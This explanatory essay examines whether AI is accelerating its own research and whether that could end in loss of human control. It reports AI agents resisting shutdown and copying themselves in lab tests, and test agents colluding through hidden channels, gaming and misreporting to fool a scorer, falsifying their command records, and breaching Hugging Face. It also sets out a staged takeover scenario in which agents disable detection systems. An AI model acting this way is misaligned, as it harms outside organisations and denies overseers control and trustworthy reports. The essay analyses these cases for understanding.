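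Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a harvesting robot that quickly picks the apples within its reach and leaves the rest for people. Gains could therefore be large at first and then stop. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, looked for this pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that a further gain of 1 percent took a person about 16 hours. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest when METR gave six models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000.

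Limits can also appear when AI improves only one part of a system. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, and further work on that process achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

### Capability and power

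Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may be as important as electricity or the internet, which they also count as normal technologies, but they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that will soon escape human direction. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can and should remain in control of it.

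"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products from them, and adopting those products across society, each of which takes time. Factories needed nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings, production lines and jobs around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, people have good reason to wait until a system has proved reliable. A high benchmark score isn't enough to prove this, because real work includes situations that the benchmark left out. Much practical knowledge also exists only inside organisations, and AI developers can't collect it without working with them.

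In discussing superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change the world around it. They argue that humans became powerful mainly through tools and institutions, not larger brains, and that AI would be one more tool. A capable AI system still needs access to money, machines or decision-making before it can do much, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold that access until the system has succeeded at less important work. Companies can also use audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

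They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and give more attention to accidents, misuse, inequality and the concentration of power. They mainly recommend resilience, which means strengthening institutions and defences so that society can absorb failures. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and leave fewer people working on defence.

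This is a good argument against a sudden transformation of the whole economy but a weaker one against a software intelligence explosion, because AI companies can adopt their own tools without waiting for hospitals or factories. According to Globaia, a data-visualisation project that compiles published research, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. The company had given AI considerable access very quickly, though with supervision of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

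Slow adoption could still hold back the wider effects, and so could slow tests. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that search for discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Greater intelligence helps an agent choose what to test, but each test takes just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the simulated physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This result follows partly from Luuk's decision to fix the length of a test in advance. Still, it explains why AI research could accelerate much more than drug development, and Luuk accepts that slow tests are a weaker objection to a rapid explosion in purely digital work.

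AI companies also depend on the outside world for chips, electricity and income. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends on more compute, such cancellations would slow AI's self-improvement even after AI had taken over the research.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

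Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these objections in one calculation. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, a condition they call "self-sustaining acceleration". It is less demanding than growth to infinity and doesn't require AI to do all the research.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability by combining more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. GPT-5, for example, scores 150. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

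- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- **The response of ability to better algorithms** is about 6.5. A given percentage improvement in algorithms should raise the index as much as the same improvement in compute, and they can estimate the effect of compute from existing models.
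- **The response of research effort to better AI** is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. There is almost no direct evidence for it.

To meet the condition, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15 percent, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

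To roughly estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below 15 percent even though the engineers probably overestimated their gains. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not sustaining itself but was getting stronger.

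The threshold is much less certain than the calculation suggests. The paper also cites an estimate, covering every stage of development, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent gain would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

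Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be narrow. AI might quickly get better at writing efficient code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer, but improve slowly at work that needs judgement. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI research could then speed up a great deal while most of the economy changed at an ordinary pace.

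### What the companies had measured by September 2026

Anthropic published the most detailed record of AI's share of AI research. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated AI's part in each every month, on a scale from no AI to full automation. At the level called "AI leads", Anthropic's model Claude takes a general request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026. Globaia lists the shares from March to August as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 percent. No part of the work was fully automated.

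Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, which is a weakness. When it compared them with staff ratings, they matched exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time, so Claude's ratings were at least no more erratic than people's. A larger limitation is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A company could give a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little speed if the remaining tasks determine how long the work takes.

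In its published risk report for August, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its research. AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR later calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

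OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. A chart in OpenAI's report, described by Willison (2026), shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI's researchers evidently found the agents useful, but spending is an input to research and is weak evidence of what they discovered. The technology writer Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's data the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and concluded that the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks had been flat.

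Epoch AI found that the highest score across the industry on its capabilities index had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Models that don't reason step by step before answering had improved by only 6 points a year. A straight line on this index still means rapid progress, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute or an equivalent improvement in algorithms. But the line was not getting steeper, so there was no sign that progress was speeding itself up.

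### The November 2026 evidence

That picture changed with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on staff, compute and benchmark results, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Globaia gives the underlying slopes as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. This is a 1.9-fold increase, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

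METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI mostly helped human researchers and did not yet make the most important contributions by itself.

The result depends partly on which models METR counts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind in 2025, some of its rapid progress may have been catching up. Including the unreleased models raises the estimate. In the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit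 a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased ones rule that out.

The benchmarks may mislead. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's warnings that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. By Cunningham and colleagues' arithmetic, a 12-fold gain over 16 points would just about reach the 15 percent threshold. But the newest internal models were presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point would be smaller even if the 12-fold figure is accurate.

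METR saw no shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This finding bears on the sceptics' objections, but METR had little confidence in it and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Cunningham and Whitfill, who contributed to the research on both sides of the earlier argument, also worked on METR's assessment.

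Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 saying that this model probably did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

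The wider index also rose in November, with Globaia putting Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 169 by the time of the new score. That puts the new model around four months ahead of the trend. One high score can't show that the trend has changed, especially as Epoch's revisions can move earlier scores by a few points.

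By December 2026, AI was clearly speeding up AI research at one leading company, perhaps by a factor of two, but nobody had shown that the speed-up would keep growing.

### Telling an explosion from fast progress

A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, points out that a savings account paying 1 percent interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Faster growth makes more difference, but a single increase in the growth rate is still not an explosion. On the capabilities index, steady exponential progress appears as a straight line, and a one-time speed-up as a steeper straight line. In an explosion, the line would keep getting steeper, with each ten-point gain taking less time than the last.

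METR's two slopes can't distinguish the last two cases, as Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman argued in the newsletter *Scheme*. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated that 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the doubled pace simply continued, and four to five years, according to their model, if every gain accelerated the next. New scores over the following months should therefore help tell the cases apart, provided that analysts don't mistake more frequent releases for faster progress. Epoch AI reduces that risk in one of its tests by drawing a line between successive record scores, so that the number of releases matters less.

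The clearest sign that a self-sustaining loop had caused a steeper line would be progress that kept accelerating while a company's staff and compute stayed the same. No leading company is likely to run that experiment, but a slowdown in chip supply would come close to it. If progress slowed by as much as compute growth did, the loop would be weak. Deliberate pauses make this harder to judge. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next frontier model from November to January to improve its safeguards. He also called for legal limits on recursive self-improvement. A flatter line in early 2027 might reflect such pauses rather than a shortage of ideas or chips.

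Companies could learn more by testing each new model on their own research. If they gave it to some teams at random and left the others with the previous one, they could estimate the gain for each point on the index and compare it with the 15 percent threshold. A gain that grew with every model would suggest a strengthening loop, while a shrinking one would suggest that AI had already made the improvements within its reach. It would also help to know whether AI was taking over choosing research questions and allocating compute, because those are the human tasks most likely to hold up the rest.

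A broad explosion should eventually appear in work that is difficult to check, so even dramatic progress in mathematics is poor evidence of one. In late November, the newsletter thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with a proof written in a language that a computer can verify. Cunningham and colleagues expected a narrow acceleration to appear first in fields like this.

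The same newsletter reported that OpenAI had published a record of how well its models predict text after their initial training, proposed using this measure to monitor the pace of development, and asked other companies to publish theirs. This would give outsiders regular figures that don't depend on benchmarks the best models have already mastered, but it wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from AI systems doing research and how much from human researchers or additional chips.

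## Why would an intelligence explosion end in loss of human control?

Fast progress alone wouldn't make an intelligence explosion a disaster. The argument for catastrophe needs four further claims:

- Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intended.
- Most goals would give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
- A system much more capable than people could act on those reasons and succeed.
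- Progress would be too fast for people to notice the problem and correct it.

Someone who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all four at about 41 percent. Yudkowsky has objected to this kind of calculation, complaining that anyone can make an event look unlikely by cutting it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability. He has a point, because the claims partly support one another. For instance, fast progress makes mistaken goals harder to find. But the claims are still worth examining separately, because the evidence for some is much better than for others.

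### Bostrom's argument about goals

Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence*. His claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal is called the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom then argued, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its present goal, improves its abilities and controls more resources. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Given enough power, it would turn the Earth into paper clips and the machinery for making them. People would be an obstacle, even if the AI had no hostility toward them, because they would be using materials it needed and might switch it off.

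Bostrom argued that testing a system before giving it any power can't show that its goals are good. While people can still shut the system down, behaving well is its best strategy whatever its goals are. He called this problem the "treacherous turn". He also thought that if one project advanced much faster than the rest, its AI might become able to dominate the world before anyone else had a system strong enough to oppose it.

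The orthogonality thesis shows that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but not that training is likely to produce them, since developers don't pick goals at random. Bostrom mostly imagined a machine with one clear final goal, whereas the AI systems of 2026 are neural networks in which nobody can identify the goal. He was less certain than many of his readers remember. He titled his chapter on the danger "Is the default outcome doom?" and spent much of the rest of the book on ways to prevent it.

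### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody knows what most of the numbers mean. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere.

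Their main comparison is with evolution, which in effect trained humans to pass on their genes. Humans instead acquired tastes that used to help with this, such as a liking for sweet food. Once people had the technology, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire preferences that matched helpfulness only while its options were limited.

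Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because developers can test their safeguards only on systems too weak to defeat them. The first real test would come with a system strong enough to escape, and people might not get a second try. Speed therefore matters less to them than it did to Bostrom. They would also expect slow progress to end badly if it led to superintelligence built with present methods.

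Soares writes in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. He and Yudkowsky want governments to stop the work worldwide.

The evolutionary comparison is good evidence that training can produce goals its designer didn't choose, but weaker evidence about how bad those goals would be. AI developers can, to some extent, inspect a model and change its training when something goes wrong, which evolution could not do with human brains. Human goals also still partly match what evolution selected for, since most people care a great deal about their children. The comparison can't establish that AI goals would end up so far from the intended ones that they leave no room for people, which the claim in the book's title depends on.

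### The more cautious case

Bengio accepts much of this reasoning but is less confident in its conclusion. He argues that AI systems trained to pursue goals may come to protect themselves and deceive their overseers, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. He considers the size of the risk unknown, but thinks the possible harm is severe enough to justify avoiding it. He has proposed building AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

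He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts write for governments. The 2026 edition, published in February, treats loss of control as a possible future but does not call extinction the default outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the report found present systems incapable of causing a loss of control. But the report also found that AI was improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without supervision, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

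It reports that AI models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up before release. This bears directly on Bostrom's treacherous turn. Developers now have less reason to trust good test results, though this doesn't mean that the models were hiding bad goals.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, better tests and monitoring will work at first but fail when they are most needed. But Bengio thinks research might still show how to build powerful AI safely, or show that the danger is smaller than he fears.

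### Why would a machine resist shutdown?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire to survive or dominate. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans have these drives because evolution selected for them, and that machines, which didn't evolve, would have a survival instinct only if somebody built one in.

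But Bostrom's argument doesn't require a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot that planned well enough would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody had programmed it to value survival.

LeCun answers that designers would notice such a flaw and write safeguards into the machine's objective. But developers of language models can't do this and know that the safeguard will hold. They train the model to behave well and then test whether it does. LeCun agrees that language models are hard to control, which is one reason he favours a different design. His argument therefore applies better to the machines he hopes to build than to those in use.

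Israel Hayom (2026) reports that laboratory tests have found power-seeking behaviour in existing AI models, including attempts to copy themselves to other servers to avoid shutdown. Researchers usually design such tests so that a model's assigned goal conflicts with a plan to replace it. The results therefore show what a model can do in that situation, not what it normally does. Language models might also acquire the habit LeCun says machines lack through imitation, because they learn from text written by people, who did evolve a fear of death.

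### How would it actually happen?

The claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity has the least support. For a September 2026 analysis, published by Scripps News as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, CNN asked people on both sides of the debate how software would kill 8.3 billion people.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that an AI much smarter than current systems could trick a person into making and releasing a disease. Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory and need no accomplice. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thought both underestimated how much work this would take. He compared it to building with Lego without instructions, where one piece out of place makes the whole model collapse. He said that if biology were as easy as they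 assumed, drug design would be easy too. He added that chemical weapons are rare, even though their blueprints are already public, because laws and controls on supplies work well in the physical world.

This objection is strong against the idea that a brilliant design is enough, but weaker against an AI with many human helpers, which could fail repeatedly and try again. It also relies on controls that people designed to stop other people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* finds little evidence on either side of the debate about biological attacks. Successful attacks have been very rare, partly because few people have both the motive and the skill. AI might supply some of the missing skill, which would make an attack by people more likely but would not show that AI could carry one out against everybody's wishes.

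Nuclear weapons raise similar difficulties. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told CNN that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet and follow much stricter engineering standards than ordinary software. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) cites a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which reached a similar conclusion about whether AI could cause nuclear weapons to be used "at present". RAND warned that this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions.

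A researcher at RAND, writing in Scientific American, doesn't rule out human extinction but calls each route to it immensely challenging. An AI would have to adopt extinction as its objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. He writes that none of the scenarios RAND studied could happen by accident.

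Soares, by contrast, expects AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing other goals. He told CNN that if escaped AI systems had no concern for people and any goal that more computers would help them achieve, they would remake the world into a form people could not survive. His position differs from RAND's partly because RAND studied an attack on humanity, while he describes what would follow once machines run their own industrial economy. He thinks the point of no return would be robots that can build factories and more robots. That would require something like the automated production of chips and robots that Davidson and colleagues consider the slowest part of an intelligence explosion. CNN noted that Elon Musk had repeatedly missed his own deadlines for bringing a humanoid robot to market.

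Soares also says that the details don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination. He worries about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own weapons. Xing called this kind of appeal "handwaving". He said it may be enough for a debate, but legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. The critic in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Would AI Actually Kill All Humans?* calls it a catch-22, since only a superintelligence could say what a superintelligence would do.

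Khlaaf's broader objection is that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, or it starts to resemble a religious one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps, just as they know an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. But people are sure about ice because they have often seen it melt, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. If the reply to every obstacle is that a superintelligence would find a method nobody has imagined, no evidence about obstacles could count against the prediction.

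Her objection applies to some parts of the argument more than others. The claims about what training produces, and about whether AI systems gather resources nobody gave them, concern machines that already exist, and they were tested unintentionally in July 2026.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an AI agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had deliberately switched off filters that would have blocked hacking, but it had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

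The most detailed account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any important removals.

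The trouble began with impossible tasks, since the specified flaw cannot yield the flag in an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could all download software from the same internal store, and one of them discovered that it could create folders there with names other agents could read, so it used a folder name to ask for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files.

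The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. Their largest joint projects aimed to fool that scorer. Some agents thought that records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, might reveal how the scorer worked. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. About 30 hours later, another was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Around 700 agents took part in the attack.

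Wijk and colleagues found that the agents carried out the attack mostly to get information about the scorer. Early accounts, including The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?*, had described it as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's real scorer never read the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated and received full marks.

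The agents also tried to falsify their own records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The investigators found small, easily spotted examples but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Whenever an agent's recorded reasoning discussed tampering, the aim was to deceive the scorer, not a person.

Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part, even though they recognised in their recorded reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. A LessWrong page on the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and declined to participate.

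The attack faded after a large group of agents stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also attacked outside organisations during safety tests, according to a ZDNET column reposted on SoylentNews. Anadolu Agency put the number of organisations at three. Separately, researchers found about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on collusion.wiki, gives the researchers' best guess, which is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed research task and read-only access to the internet. They think the agents found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and methods for getting round their restrictions. The researchers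 could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning, so their account of the motive is less certain than the one in the Hugging Face case.

### Warning shot or engineering failure?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) was more alarmed, writing that the events matched earlier predictions so closely that readers would have rejected them in a work of fiction as "too on the nose".

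In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave her own view, separate from the investigation, that the incident felt more than halfway to "full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In the takeover she had in mind, agents first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and disable the systems meant to find it. They then draw in newer, more capable models. The company gradually hands more of its work to AI until the hidden group controls it, and by then governments and armies may depend on the same systems. Cotra thought agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

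Cotra's forecast is more specific than most in this debate, but it concerns what agents will be able to do, and they could have an ability without anyone seeing them use it. The later steps would also require agents to keep a shared aim from one generation of models to the next. These agents had been working on tasks that would end within days, and Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

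The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward saw no rebellion in the breach. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". He spoke in July, before the investigators reported. The instructions they later described limited the agents to the specified flaw, and the agents discussed that limit at length while looking for ways round it. Woodward was right that this was cheating and not a revolt, but the agents were not simply following orders.

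Other critics blame OpenAI. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the company had not properly restricted its agents and that the press repeated the industry's dramatic version. In the ZDNET column, Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who helped develop ExploitGym, says the test is meant to run in isolation with tightly restricted network access. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a partisan summary of an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, goes further and claims that engineers saw a model exploiting the weakness and let it continue. Wijk and colleagues weren't permitted to examine OpenAI's safeguards, so they can't confirm or rule out that claim. But they report that OpenAI had found agents with unauthorised control of the software store before the attack, paused some tests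 to fix the problem, and restarted on 7 July.

OpenAI made serious mistakes, but this doesn't remove the concern about AI. A well-sealed test would have stopped these agents from reaching Hugging Face, but it would not have changed how they responded to an impossible task. Loss of control in the real world would presumably also involve mistakes by companies in a hurry.

Townhall also plays down the number of agents because about 95 percent were copies of a single unreleased research model. But the case for an intelligence explosion depends on companies running huge numbers of copies, and copies share their faults. Among a thousand human contractors, many would probably have refused or reported the others.

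John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times (*'Primarily a PR story'*) that OpenAI was advertising its technology's power by stressing its danger. The company does have that incentive, and it chose the word "unprecedented". But Hugging Face had reported the attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the most damaging details came from investigators OpenAI hadn't paid.

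Commentators also disagree about how to describe the agents' behaviour. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the message boards as secret AI civilisations. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called his account dangerously misleading, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed. Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things, and he thought the lesson was to improve testing and isolation. Words such as "civilisation" and "sacrifice" suggest feelings and loyalties that nobody has shown the agents to have, though the agents did the same damage whether or not they have them. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases, which could explain the apparent altruism.

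The breach is good evidence of misalignment. The Indian Express distinguishes a capability failure, in which an AI system can't do its task, from an alignment failure, in which it does the task in a way that conflicts with what people expect. The agents' behaviour was an alignment failure, because their developers wanted to measure hacking skill and the agents pursued a passing score. They also gathered passwords, computing power and helpers because these were useful, much as Bostrom predicted. But some gave up their own chance of success for the group. This fits his argument better than it fits a simple survival instinct, because a system that values survival only as a means has no reason to protect itself when something else serves the goal better.

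The evidence on superintelligence is much weaker. The agents were skilled and very numerous, but they spent days trying to deceive a scorer that was not there, and Hugging Face shut them out by cancelling their access. Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents had a lasting ambition beyond the test. The investigation's terms excluded whether they would have done worse harm in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fix would work. This work could take months for a single incident.

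The agents went from a stolen password to control of a server in little more than a day, but OpenAI did not say publicly that they were its own until 21 July. The three investigators could not read so much material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), but he doubted that this would remain true of future models. All this happened at the ordinary pace of AI research in 2026. If research went ten times as fast, a company might have replaced the model several times before anyone understood what the first one had done.

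### Extinction, disempowerment and recoverable disaster

People who talk about losing control of AI may mean very different outcomes. One is extinction, in which everyone dies. Another is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never again decide their own future. A third is a recoverable disaster, in which many people may suffer or die but the survivors keep or regain control. Israel Hayom gives the example of cyberattacks that disable power grids or financial networks and break down the social order that depends on them.

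Extinction and disempowerment are both existential risks in the usual sense, and writers often treat them as one. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", either quickly or gradually. But humanity could be disempowered without going extinct. In Larsen's most optimistic scenario, described by CNN, nations agree on how to develop AI and people begin to settle space, yet machines still end up in charge. Some researchers think people could also lose control without a takeover, by handing over more and more of their work and decisions to AI.

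Many of the best objections apply only to extinction. Xing's doubts about engineered disease and Khlaaf's about nuclear weapons concern ways of killing people, and have little bearing on an AI that gains influence through money, persuasion or its usefulness to governments. Such a system would not have to reach every isolated community or survive without human technicians. While it still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories, it would have a practical reason to keep them alive.

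Disempowerment is therefore the easier of the two permanent outcomes to bring about, and probably the harder to recognise. People would notice an epidemic or a blackout within days and could respond. But if officials and company directors kept their posts and could no longer overrule the systems advising them, people might not notice the change.

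## What is known about AI's near-term gains and job losses?

The economic effects of AI are easier to measure than the danger of losing control of it. By late 2026, economists had about four years of data on jobs, pay and output since the release of ChatGPT. The data show large productivity gains in some work, especially programming, and no general loss of jobs. They also show a fall in the number of young people working in the occupations where AI can do the most, though economists disagree about how much of that fall AI has caused.

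### How one gain can cut jobs or add them

Most jobs consist of several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, an employer needs less labour for the same output. But that output becomes cheaper to make, and if its price falls, customers may buy more of it, so the employer needs more people for the remaining tasks. Customers can also spend what they save on other things, which creates work elsewhere. New technology creates new tasks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on freelancers that found demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent.

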